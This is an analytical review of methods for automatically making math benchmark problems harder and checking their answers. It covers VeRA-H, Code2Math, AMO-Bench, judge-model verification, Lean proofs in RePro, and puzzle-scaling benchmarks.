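Harder inputs mostly add calculation. Euclid's method takes no more insight with twenty divisions than with three. But if a problem has a hidden shortcut, larger inputs can make the shortcut necessary. A solver might list the colourings of a five-lamp ring by hand, but a ring of 24 lamps has 16,777,218, and counting those on paper requires the step-by-step argument. A program can still find that number by brute force. At sizes too large for a solver to list but small enough for a computer to search, the problem requires insight that its author doesn't need to have.

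Added intermediate quantities also tend to add calculation, especially when the solver can deal with them one after another, as with Alice's purchase. They make a problem harder when the parts interact. For example, Sun and colleagues ask for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The solver has to combine knowledge of common factors of whole numbers with the ability to factorise polynomials. The polynomials factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

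Tighter constraints can require new insight or only add work, as the lamp problem shows. Of the four changes, replacing a special condition is the most likely to require new insight, because shortcuts often depend on special conditions. In the triangle problem, solvers who relied on the midpoint of the chord need a new approach, while those who used the general identity only have more algebra to do.

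OMEGA gives some evidence that the distinction matters for models as well as people. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on easier problems and tested them on problems that were harder in one of three ways. Some were larger versions of the training problems, such as counting the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon after training on an octagon. Some combined two skills the models had learned separately, and some needed a different way of thinking.

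In one example from the third group, the training problem asks how many different five-letter words someone can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Counting by the number of c's gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem asks for words of n letters, with n − 1 copies each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for a general n, but of the 3ⁿ possible strings, only the three that repeat one letter n times need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

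Training considerably improved results on the larger problems, but it helped only a little with problems that combined skills and hardly at all with those that needed a different way of thinking. Sun and colleagues trained models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current frontier models. Still, the pattern suggests that developers could fairly quickly train models to handle a test hardened only by larger inputs.

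Sun and colleagues also found that frontier models sometimes failed on very large problems because they avoided tedious calculation, not because they made arithmetic mistakes. A low score on such problems may therefore partly measure persistence, which is useful in a model but different from mathematical ingenuity.

*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewritten problem only if solving it requires insight. The system uses code to explore a seed problem and rewrite it. A separate model then scores the rewrite from 1 to 5 on its "burden of discovery", meaning how difficult it is to find the key idea. A rewrite that only adds tedious calculation scores 2, and the system rejects it. To score at least 3, a rewrite must make the standard method fail, and the highest scores go to problems where the usual approach misleads the solver.

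Under that rule, the pair of numbers that takes 20 divisions would fail. The scoring model compares the rewrite's written solution with the seed's, so its verdict on the 60° triangle could depend on which solution to the seed it was given. The rule also relies on a model's judgement of what counts as an idea. Code2Math accepts proof problems, which have no final answer for a program to compute, so it uses models to check the reasoning in the proposed solutions.

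VeRA-H can't accept problems that require a proof, because every specification needs code that returns an answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement pushes problems based on an insight towards enumeration. For example, a teacher with a good idea about words of n letters can't ask for a proof of the general rule, but it can ask for the number of qualifying words when n = 4. A program finds the answer, 78, by checking 81 strings, and a solver can also reach it by listing cases without noticing the idea.

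## Do hardened problems turn out harder, and where does the gain stop?

Hardening makes problems harder when models find the seeds easy, but new versions of very hard seeds tend to be easier than the originals. Cheng and colleagues tested their 16 models on the seeds, on the hardened versions (H, about five per seed), and on the one version per seed that a judge model had ranked hardest (H Pro). The table shows average accuracy on three sources. The raw pools contain every problem that passed the automatic checks, and the Verified sets contain those experts accepted after audit and repair.

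| Source | Number of seeds | Seeds | H, raw pool | H, Verified set | H Pro, raw pool | H Pro, Verified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024-II | 14 | 84.91% | 67.80% | 68.71% | 58.57% | 58.57% |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 58.78% | 59.45% | 53.98% | 55.02% |
| AMO-Bench | 50 | 31.75% | 42.97% | 44.56% | 38.38% | 40.16% |

AIME-2024-II consists of 14 problems from the second AIME paper of 2024. On a fourth source, a collection of older AIME problems, the models scored about 16 points lower on the raw hardened pool than on the seeds.

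AMO-Bench is the hardest source and the only one where scores clearly rose after hardening. *AMO-Bench* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 original problems from competition experts, who were paid $150 to $200 per accepted problem. Each problem had to be at least as hard as an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in the reviewers' judgment. After hardening, the models' average score on the Verified set was almost 13 points higher than on these originals.

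Models score up to 1.8 points higher on the Verified sets than on the raw pools. A correct answer counts as a mistake when the label is wrong, so some of the raw pools' apparent difficulty came from faulty problems.

### Harder, or only new?

A model may do worse on a hardened version just because the problem is new to it. Cheng and colleagues separate the effect of newness from that of hardening by using fresh versions, which are equally new but keep the seed's computation. On AIME 2024, average accuracy was 14.2 points lower on fresh versions than on the seeds. On AIME-2024-II, it was 16.2 points lower on the Verified H set and 26.3 points lower on H Pro. If newness lowered accuracy by the same amount each time, hardening accounted for only 2 points of the drop on H, but about 12 on H Pro.

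Even the 2 points are doubtful, because two models had strange results. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 85.7% on the AIME-2024-II seeds and 15.1% on the raw H pool, but 45.7% on H Pro, which should have been harder. A technical fault seems more likely than an inability to solve the H problems. Gemini 3 Pro got 17 of its 70 attempts at the seeds wrong. In the experiment with fresh versions, it got only nine of 150 attempts wrong on the full 2024 AIME, which includes those seeds. The two seed scores must come from different runs, one of which went unusually badly.

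Without these two models, average accuracy falls by 14.4 points on the raw H pool and by 14.5 points on fresh versions. By this measure, ordinary hardening made the AIME problems no harder than changing their numbers did. Accuracy still falls by 26.3 points on H Pro, so its problems are probably harder.

The comparison is only approximate because the fresh versions come from all 30 problems of 2024 and the hardened ones from 14. Some fresh versions, such as the one with a 12-sided polygon, also took more work than their seeds. With so few problems, a single one that every model solves or fails moves the H Pro average by 7 points.

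Beyond-AIME gives a cleaner comparison because the models seem largely unfamiliar with its seeds. Average accuracy was 1.0 point lower on fresh versions, 1.1 points higher on the Verified H set and 3.3 points lower on the Verified H Pro set. Hardening therefore barely changed the average until a judge selected the hardest candidates, and even then the effect was small. The effect also varied between models. On the raw H Pro pool, 13 models scored lower and three scored higher. All three that scored higher were from OpenAI, whose GPT-5 wrote the problems.

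### Does H Pro separate the best models?

The seven models that scored at least 90% on the AIME-2024-II seeds were within 4.3 points of one another. On H Pro they ranged from 58.6% to 74.3%, a spread of almost 16 points. GPT-5, which had scored 88.6% on the seeds, came first with 78.6%.

H Pro clearly creates headroom, but it doesn't show which of the best models is stronger. The gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models grew from 2.9 to 11.4 points, but this lowers Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index only from 0.98 to 0.88, which still counts as high saturation. If the index uses the full test size instead of its square root, it falls from 0.92 to 0.62, which is moderate. Under either calculation, 14 problems are too few for even an 11-point lead to mean much.

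Beyond-AIME is a larger test, and its seed problems already separated the leading models. The gap between first and fifth place grew from 8.4 points on the seeds to 11.6 on the raw H Pro pool. Hardening therefore helped most on the source that was already saturated.

### The certifiable difficulty level

Cheng and colleagues fit a straight line to the average scores from the four sources:

H = 30 + 0.47 × seed

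If the models average 85% on a set of seeds, the line predicts 70% on the hardened versions. If they average 32%, it predicts 45%. Two sources 10 points apart before hardening are less than 5 points apart afterwards.

The predicted score equals the seed score at about 57%, since 30 + 0.47 × 57 is about 57. Hardening makes problems harder if the seed score is above that point and easier if it is below. For H Pro the crossing point is 47.5%, so hardening can still increase the difficulty of somewhat harder seeds. Cheng and colleagues call the crossing point the "certifiable difficulty level". Their idea is that the pipeline tends to produce problems as hard as it can still check, however hard the seeds were.

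If the line also held for further rounds of hardening, each round would lower scores by less than the one before. Seeds with scores of 85% would produce versions with scores of 70%, then 63%, then 60%, and scores would never fall below 57%. Repeating the pipeline would therefore not produce problems of Olympiad difficulty.

### Why very hard seeds may produce easier versions

Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that the hardest seeds had been selected for being hard. For AMO-Bench, Liu and colleagues tried each candidate problem three times on several strong models and kept it only if at least two models got it wrong at least once. The hardened versions did not have to pass this test.

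This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when something about them changes. Some problems pass a difficulty filter because the models happened to do badly on them. Retesting the models on the same problems removes that part of the effect, so it was already gone from Cheng and colleagues' seed scores. Other problems pass because a particular trap or an unusual idea makes them consistently hard. A new version may lose that feature, and then the models score higher on it even if the teacher tried to make it harder.

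Another explanation is that the teacher chooses inputs small enough for a program to search. One AMO-Bench problem is about 2,024 positive numbers, and its answer is 1,382,935,444. If the teacher reduced the 2,024 numbers to six so that a program could try the possibilities, a model could try them too.

Liu and colleagues' study of 69 failures on AMO-Bench suggests why this would help the models. The most common fault, found in 18 of the failures, was enumerating cases instead of reasoning. Enumeration fails on a problem designed to defeat it, but it can succeed on a smaller version.

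The third explanation is that the judge rejects problems it can't check. According to the February version of the paper, the judge assesses five proposed answers to each problem. Two are copies of the answer program's answer, and three are deliberately wrong. The judge has to be right about at least four of the five, and its instructions are to accept an answer only if the reasoning fully justifies it.

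Suppose a problem is so hard that the judge can't confirm any of the five answers and, as instructed, rejects them all. Two of the answers are correct, so the judge gets only three out of five right. That is a failing score, so the pipeline discards the problem even though its label was correct.

In the February version, the judge rejected 44.0% of the candidates that reached this check. People reviewed 50 of these rejections and found that some were mistakes caused by the judge's limits. In a separate sample of 50 AIME variants, a stricter check led to more wrong rejections. The judge wrongly rejected 3 variants when it had to be right four times out of five, and 14 when it had to be right every time.

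Small inputs and a cautious judge are limits of the pipeline, and they fit the idea of a certifiable level. But seed selection would make new versions of AMO-Bench problems easier even if the pipeline could check answers to problems of any difficulty.

### How strong is the evidence for a limit?

The line fits well, with predictions within about 2 points of the average scores on the three Verified H sets. But it has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only four sources, one of which has 14 seeds. The sources also differ in age, style and how their authors chose the problems, so the line doesn't isolate the effect of seed difficulty.

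Fresh versions produce a similar line without any hardening. A line fitted to the three competition sources with fresh versions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Beyond-AIME) has a slope of 0.56 and crosses equality at 57%, the same point as for H. Three points are weak evidence, and any line that passes near Beyond-AIME, where scores hardly changed, has to cross at about that level. Still, a slope well below 1 and a crossing at 57% aren't enough to show a limit on what the pipeline can certify, because familiarity with the AIME seeds can produce the same pattern at the upper end.

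The best evidence for a limit is therefore the rise on AMO-Bench, the only source well below the crossing point. But its seed scores are also the least reliable, because they seem to rest on single attempts, unlike the other results. All 16 are even whole numbers, as they would be after one attempt at each of 50 problems, with each correct answer worth 2 points. Five attempts per problem would allow steps of 0.4 points.

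Liu and colleagues tested eight of the same models on AMO-Bench, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table compares their results with those of Cheng and colleagues.

| Model | Seeds, Liu and colleagues | Seeds, Cheng and colleagues | H, raw pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 56.4% | 56.0% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.0% | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 54.1% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
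| GPT-5 (high) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 51.9% | 28.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Thinking | 47.6% | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7% | 28.0% | 43.5% |
| Average | 52.5% | 39.8% | 51.3% |

These models' average score rose by almost 12 points after hardening when compared with Cheng and colleagues' own seed scores, which would mean the most difficult seeds became easier. Compared with Liu and colleagues' seed scores, the average fell by about 1 point, so hardening would have left those seeds about as hard as before.

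Bad luck on single attempts could shift one model's score by several points, but the two results for Kimi K2 Thinking are 34 points apart, so the tests must have differed in some other way. Liu and colleagues let each model write as much as it could, and most models that scored above 50% used more than 35,000 tokens per answer. A tighter length limit in the other test could explain the gap, since it would have hurt models that need long working, but this is only a guess. The same limit could also have lowered the scores on hardened versions, in which case some of the rise would come back in a fair comparison.

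Settling this would require testing models on the AMO-Bench seeds and their hardened versions together, with the same settings and many attempts at each problem. The current data support the conclusion that this pipeline adds little or no difficulty to seeds that are already very hard, but they are weaker evidence that it makes those seeds much easier.

### A level that moves with the models

The 57% is an average score for one group of models, not a fixed level of mathematical difficulty. Fitting the line to one model at a time, using the raw pools, puts the crossing near 76% for GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting and near 27% for Kimi K2-0905, on the same problems. A stronger model solves more of the seeds and more of the hardened versions, so its crossing is higher.

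Cheng and colleagues chose their 16 models in late 2025, and stronger ones soon appeared. The best of the 16 scored 92.0% on AIME 2025, while Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists GPT-5.2 at 99.0%. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still reports results for 16 models, and nobody appears to have published results for the stronger models of 2026 on the hardened sets. It is therefore unknown how much headroom the sets still have, though Apex lost most of its headroom within nine months.

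The certifiable level also depends on the teacher and the judge. A better teacher might find fast programs for problems that GPT-5 could only handle by searching small cases. The level describes what one teacher and one judge could produce for one group of models, and all three will change.

### Which hard problems are lost?

The pipeline can keep a hard problem only if the teacher can write a program that finds the answer within the time limit and the judge can tell that answer from wrong ones. The first condition rules out proofs and answers that take too long to compute. The second rules out problems whose program and label are correct but whose answer the judge can't confirm. These are the only problems the pipeline discards after solving them.

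The method trades some difficulty for verifiability, because its filters remove more hard problems than easy ones. Neither condition excludes a problem merely because the tested models can't solve it. However, the teacher and the judge are language models with similar strengths to the tested models, so a problem the tested models can't solve is more likely than an easy one to be too hard for the teacher or the judge as well.

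The trade-off between how hard a problem is and how easily its answer can be checked is not universal, since some answers, such as the factors of a large number, are hard to find but easy to check. VeRA-H faces this trade-off because it needs a program that computes the answer and a judge that can recognise it.

A stronger judge could move the limit by accepting sound problems that the current one rejects. These problems are probably harder than average, so the average score on the hardened set should fall. Better judging would not help with proofs or with programs that run too slowly.

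The gain also depends on which models are tested. If the stronger judge is one of the newest models, others of the same generation may be able to solve the problems it newly accepts. But the judge's task is easier, because it gets the teacher's reasoning and a proposed answer, while the tested models get only the question. The pipeline can produce problems that the tested models can't solve only as long as checking an answer with that help remains easier than finding it.

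## How far can the computed answers be trusted?

An answer program can run without crashing and still produce a wrong label if it solves a different problem from the one in the template. Suppose the template for the ring of five lamps counts rotated versions of a colouring as one. A program that ignores this rule returns 30 instead of 6, and rerunning it doesn't reveal the mistake.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways a program can fail to match its question. It can leave out a condition, as the lamp program does. It can compute the wrong quantity, such as the length IA in the triangle problem when the question asks for AB × AC. Or it can contain an algebra mistake, such as a wrong sign. The template can also be at fault, as in the triangle problem whose angle could be read in two ways.

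The programs for fresh versions must reproduce the seed's known answer, which guards well against such mistakes. For hardened problems, the pipeline relies on a judge model instead.

### Noise discrimination

Cheng and colleagues call the judge's check "noise discrimination". The judge assesses five proposed answers, two produced by the program and three altered. The problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right.

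The altered answers guard against a judge that approves everything, since it would be right only twice and fail. This behavior is common. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as checkers of olympiad-level solutions and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct.

A judge that guessed at random would do better, passing 19% of the time. Five yes-or-no verdicts can come out in 2⁵ = 32 ways, of which one has all five right and five have exactly four right, so the guesser passes in 6 of the 32. With up to 20 proposals per seed, even a guessing judge would usually approve the five candidates that the pipeline needs. The pipeline found five for 148 of the 150 seeds in Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right.

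PhD students in scientific and technical subjects worked through 50 AIME variants by hand to calibrate the check. When at least four of its five verdicts had to be "right", the judge accepted one faulty problem. Requiring all five removed that mistake but led to many more wrong rejections, so Cheng and colleagues settled on four.

One false acceptance in 50 is 2%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%. The variants also came from the AIME, whose problems are easier to judge than those from harder sources. The judge's 44.0% rejection rate on Beyond-AIME doesn't measure the teacher's error rate, because some of the rejected problems were sound.

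### When the teacher and the judge make the same mistake

GPT-5 is both the teacher and the judge. Suppose it overlooks the rule about rotations both when it writes the lamp program and when it judges the result. As judge, it works out 30, accepts both copies of 30 and rejects the three altered answers. The wrong label gets a perfect score because the check measures whether the judge agrees with the program.

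The altered answers don't help in this case because they stay close to the program's answer. In the code that Cheng and colleagues published in February, a whole-number answer changes by between 1 and 9, so the judge would see only numbers between 21 and 39, never the correct answer, 6. A more careful judge could still catch the error by working out 6 for itself. It would then reject all five proposals and get only three verdicts right, so the pipeline would correctly discard the problem.

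Two uses of the same model are especially likely to share an oversight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes tend to coincide, especially when the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. Using another company's model as the judge should therefore help, but would not make it fully independent.

*Hard2Verify* offers some reassurance about GPT-5 as a checker. Experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and Pandit and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the experts'. GPT-5 was the best checker, and its success rates on sound and flawed solutions averaged 89.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so GPT-5 wasn't unusually bad at catching its own.

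All three models were usually better at checking their solutions than at writing them, which supports the idea behind noise discrimination. But finding a gap in a written proof differs from noticing that a program leaves out part of the question. Even the best checker was also wrong about one time in ten.

### The expert audit

The revision of VeRA from November 2026 reports what happened when experts checked the problems themselves.

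| | Fresh versions | Hardened candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Problems audited | 220 | 2,299 |
| Accepted at first | 220 (100%) | 1,733 (75.4%) |
| Accepted after repair | none needed | 2,187 (95.1%) |
| Rejected | 0 | 112 (4.9%) |

The error rate could be above zero even though the experts found no faults in 220 fresh versions. If a share e of all such problems were faulty, the chance of drawing 220 sound ones would be (1 − e)²²⁰, which drops to 5% when e is 1.4%. Cheng and colleagues give 1.4% as an upper bound on the error rate. They also give a more cautious bound of 2.0%, because problems from the same program tend to be right or wrong together. This bound comes from the same calculation with 149 independent cases, the number of programs behind the 220 problems, leaving out the 11 restated seeds. Both bounds assume that the experts missed no errors.

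Almost a quarter of the hardened candidates failed the first audit, although all of them had passed noise discrimination. That is far above the 2% from the calibration, but the figures are not directly comparable because the calibration counted false acceptances among all 50 variants, including those the judge rejected. Even so, the small calibration sample clearly made the problems that reach the final set look better than they are.

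The overall acceptance rate also hides differences between the sources. More than half of the candidates, 1,321 of the 2,299, came from the collection of older AIME problems. Candidates from AMO-Bench, the hardest source, were accepted least often. The pipeline is therefore least reliable on hard problems, which are the kind people would most like it to produce.

Repairs rescued 454 of the 566 failed candidates. For instance, when a template can be read in two ways, more precise wording can remove the ambiguity without any change to the program.

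Scores changed much less than one might expect from these numbers. The models averaged 43.0% on the AMO-Bench versions. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong, correcting them could have raised that average to about 57%, but the average on the Verified set was only 44.6%. Many faults were probably in wording that the models happened to interpret in the same way as the teacher. Others may have affected problems that the models would have got wrong anyway.

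H Pro passed the first audit less often than the ordinary hardened set. One likely reason is that the judge that ranks the candidates rates confused or contradictory questions as difficult. If one of a seed's five candidates is faulty, a random choice would pick it 20% of the time, but a judge twice as likely to pick it as any one of the others would pick it a third of the time. The two sets came from separate pools, so the teacher may also have made more mistakes in the second one.

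Choosing problems because models fail them raises the share with wrong labels. Suppose a test has 100 problems, five of them labelled with the wrong answer, and a model can solve 90% of the problems. It will be marked wrong on about 14 or 15, including the five with wrong labels. Keeping only those problems would raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to about a third.

### From "human-free" to audited

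The February 2026 version of VeRA had "Human-Free Verification" in its subtitle, and its abstract claimed reliable labels "without human involvement". That version acknowledged that a few incorrect specifications might remain and suggested auditing a small sample. The November revision, which includes the audit results, says that hardened problems still need an audit before use.

The original promise holds up well for fresh versions, but it saves auditors less work on hardened problems. The pipeline takes at most two candidates from each of the teacher's proposals, so five hardened versions of one seed come from at least three programs. An auditor has to check each program separately and read its code before approving all its future problems.

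An audit is still much less work than writing 2,187 competition problems from scratch. Tests written by experts need checking too, since errors have been found in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems.

### Can a panel of models replace the experts?

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models could judge answers more reliably by debating them. Five agents, all running on the same model, discussed 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 55.1% without debate to 92.5% with it. A debate took up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with five per problem for noise discrimination.

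That is a large improvement, and 25 calls cost far less than an expert's time. But precision doesn't measure how many correct answers a panel rejects. A panel can reach high precision by accepting only answers that are easy to confirm, and a pipeline that used it would lose more of its hardest problems. Several answers also belonged to the same problem, so the effective sample size is closer to the 58 problems than to the 195 answers.

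Five agents that share a model don't provide five independent opinions, either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten different judge models made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives that number. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is:

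n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Five judges with the same correlation would count as about 2.7. Copies of one model probably share more errors, and with a correlation of 0.5, five copies would count as only about 1.7.

The formula applies to judges who vote separately, but agents in a debate can change one another's minds. If one agent notices the rule about rotations, it can tell the other four. If none notices, further rounds won't help, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes judges share. For hardened problems, a partial expert audit could provide those examples.

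### Proving the answer in Lean

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's opinion of an answer with a formal proof. Its five-step pipeline works with rewritten versions of GSM8K and MATH problems that are meant to be about as hard as the originals.

1. A language model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the seed problem without solving it, then screens the result for ambiguity, contradictions and unrealistic conditions.
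2. A second model translates the problem into a statement in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs. The statement has to compile.
3. Qwen3-Max compares the statement with the English text three times. All three verdicts must be that they match.
4. A third model, trained to write Lean proofs, gets up to three attempts at proving the statement, and Lean checks each proof.
5. Qwen3-Max copies the answer from the proof, without calculating or simplifying anything, and confirms that it is the quantity the question asks for.

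One of the rewritten problems has two square plots of land with sides of 1,873 metres. The sides of one plot grow by y metres and those of the other shrink by y metres, and the task is to find the smallest y for which their areas differ by at least the area of an original plot. The difference is (1873 + y)² − (1873 − y)² = 4 × 1873 × y, which has to be at least 1873², so the smallest y is 1873/4. The Lean proof establishes that this value works and that no smaller positive value does, whereas a program that only returned 1873/4 would not establish either.

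Zhou and colleagues compared RePro with three earlier methods. In Auto-Dataset and ITD, a language model rewrites the problem. In VarBench, as in VeRA, a model writes a template and a program that computes the answer.

| Method | Correct answers, GSM8K | Correct answers, MATH | Yield, GSM8K | Yield, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 59.2% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
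| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |

About one in eight of VarBench's MATH answers was wrong, which shows that a program running without errors is weak evidence that its answer is correct. VarBench's candidates included a program that ran normally but returned the wrong number and a question that began by stating that a week has eight days. VeRA's fresh versions did much better in their audit, but the two studies used different problems and models, so we can't tell which safeguard made the difference.

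RePro's perfect score is partly true by definition, because a problem without a verified proof never enters the final set. A human check of 600 RePro problems is stronger evidence. The auditors saw only the original problem, the new one and its answer, and found no faults. By the same calculation as for VeRA's fresh versions, that puts the error rate below about 0.5%. This result calls for some caution, because the auditors agreed with the automatic verdicts in all 7,200 judgements across the four methods, including those on whether a question was ambiguous, and people rarely agree that perfectly on such matters.

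Some models improved on the new problems, but Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, lost 21.1 points on the easiest level of MATH. Zhou and colleagues found that several rewritten questions stated their conditions more clearly than the originals.

Because RePro requires proofs, it loses most of the difficult problems. Its yield on MATH falls from 92.2% at the easiest of five levels to 33.7% at the hardest. In a trial with 30 problems from AIME 2025, it produced nothing. The model that wrote the proofs has only eight billion parameters, and a stronger one would keep more problems. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the yield on MATH from 50.2% to 59.2%. For now, though, RePro works best on problems that strong models already solve reliably.

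### What a proof leaves open

Lean guarantees that the formal statement is true, but only the models in steps 2, 3 and 5 connect that statement to the English question. Another RePro problem is to find the cost per sheet of four sketchbooks that have 80 sheets each and cost $16 in total. Lean confirms that 1,600 cents divided by 320 is 5. If the question had been about the cost per side of a sheet, but the translation had still divided by 320, Lean would still have confirmed 5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they screen the translation but don't prove it correct.

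Some translation errors are harmless because they make the statement unprovable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (in the simplest case, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty. An empty set has no points where a maximum could occur, so the statement is false and no proof exists. RePro would discard the problem, so the error would only reduce the number of problems it produces.

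Errors that make a statement true but trivial are more dangerous. For example, a theorem might be meant to state that there is a point x where a function is at least as large as at every point y. If a translation swaps the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y", the theorem requires only that each y have some x where the function is at least as large, and x = y always works. A prover would finish quickly, and Lean would accept the result. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found comparable errors in a widely used set of formal problems, including simplified goals, missing parts of the question and extra assumptions that made the proof easier.

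Such mistakes are common on harder material. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems that translate university-level mathematics into Lean. The team's own system produced statements that compiled for 87.2% of 227 texts, but two judge models accepted the meaning of the compiled statements for only 57.7% of the texts. The judges were sometimes too strict, but a closer review of seven simpler systems found that for six of them, at least 78% of the rejected translations were wrong.

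RePro's defence is the threefold comparison in step 3, which is weaker than it sounds. All three verdicts come from Qwen3-Max at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so the second and third verdicts will mostly repeat the first. Qwen3-Max also wrote the question, so its verdicts may rely on what the question was supposed to mean, even if the wording is unclear.

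The human check suggests that this is good enough for school problems, whose translations are short. Hardened problems would be more difficult to translate correctly because they have extra conditions. Nobody has yet reported using RePro on them, and the current prover would prove few of them.

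## What other automatic ways of raising difficulty are there?

VeRA-H's labels need an audit because every hardened problem has a new, unchecked computation. Some other methods avoid this risk by keeping a trusted computation and making the problem larger, rearranging its answer options or hiding it in a story. Others let models invent problems without an answer program, and then need more models to check the answers.

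### Larger puzzles

Many puzzles can be made in any size, and the same program can solve a given puzzle at every size. *NPHardEval* (2023) tested models on such puzzles and sorted the puzzles by complexity class, which describes how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one within the time limit for P. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

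If wires join the lamps in an arbitrary network instead of a ring, deciding whether two colours are enough is in P, but deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. Every model tested in *NPHardEval* became less accurate as the tasks became more complex, and accuracy dropped markedly on NP-hard problems.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 44 tasks and 101 models. For puzzles with constraints, a solver finds every valid answer before the model is given the question. The program skips puzzles that have no valid answer and accepts any valid answer when there are several. For example, there are two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard so that none attacks another, and either counts as correct.

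The program also estimates how long the answer will be. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens. If the answer might exceed a model's output limit, the program cuts the puzzle's size by a fifth and checks again.

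On the ten hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.2% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.2%. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% and GPT-5 nano's by 44.0%. These drops are consistent with the objection that a model able to run code can often reproduce the program that computed the correct answer.

The paper classes all ten hard tasks as NP-complete, but the Tower of Hanoi isn't, since a short rule gives every move. A task's complexity class is also a poor guide to how hard one small puzzle is. The logic puzzles in this group have three to eight true-or-false variables, so a solver can work out even the largest by checking 256 combinations.

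### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used puzzles of increasing size to argue that reasoning models have a basic limit. It tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models' written reasoning also began to get shorter, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit.

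One of the puzzles, River Crossing, was faulty. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can get at most five pairs across. The experiment included larger groups with the same boat, so it marked models as failing on puzzles that had no solution. The paper reports a repeat of the experiment with only solvable puzzles.

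Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 crossings. The impossible puzzles therefore exaggerated the failure but didn't cause it.

River Crossing also shows that size can be a poor measure of difficulty. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but no further thought. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is much smaller but harder.

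The other criticism concerned output limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write. If a model repeats the full list of moves after every step, it needs about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens for n disks, so a 64,000-token limit allows only six disks. If it writes the list once, the same limit allows twelve, and a model couldn't write out the full solution for thirteen even if it could work out every move.

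This explains failures on the largest towers, but not why models stopped far short of the limit on smaller ones. They may have given up on a tedious task, as some models did in OMEGA.

Rare mistakes can also make a model's success rate collapse as disks are added. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks less than 2% of the time. A graph of these results would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

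Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that the models had more trouble carrying out the method than finding it. Making a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi larger adds calculation and tests persistence rather than insight. A solver like the one in BeyondBench can easily rule out impossible puzzles, but it can't change what a long puzzle tests.

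### Recombined answer options

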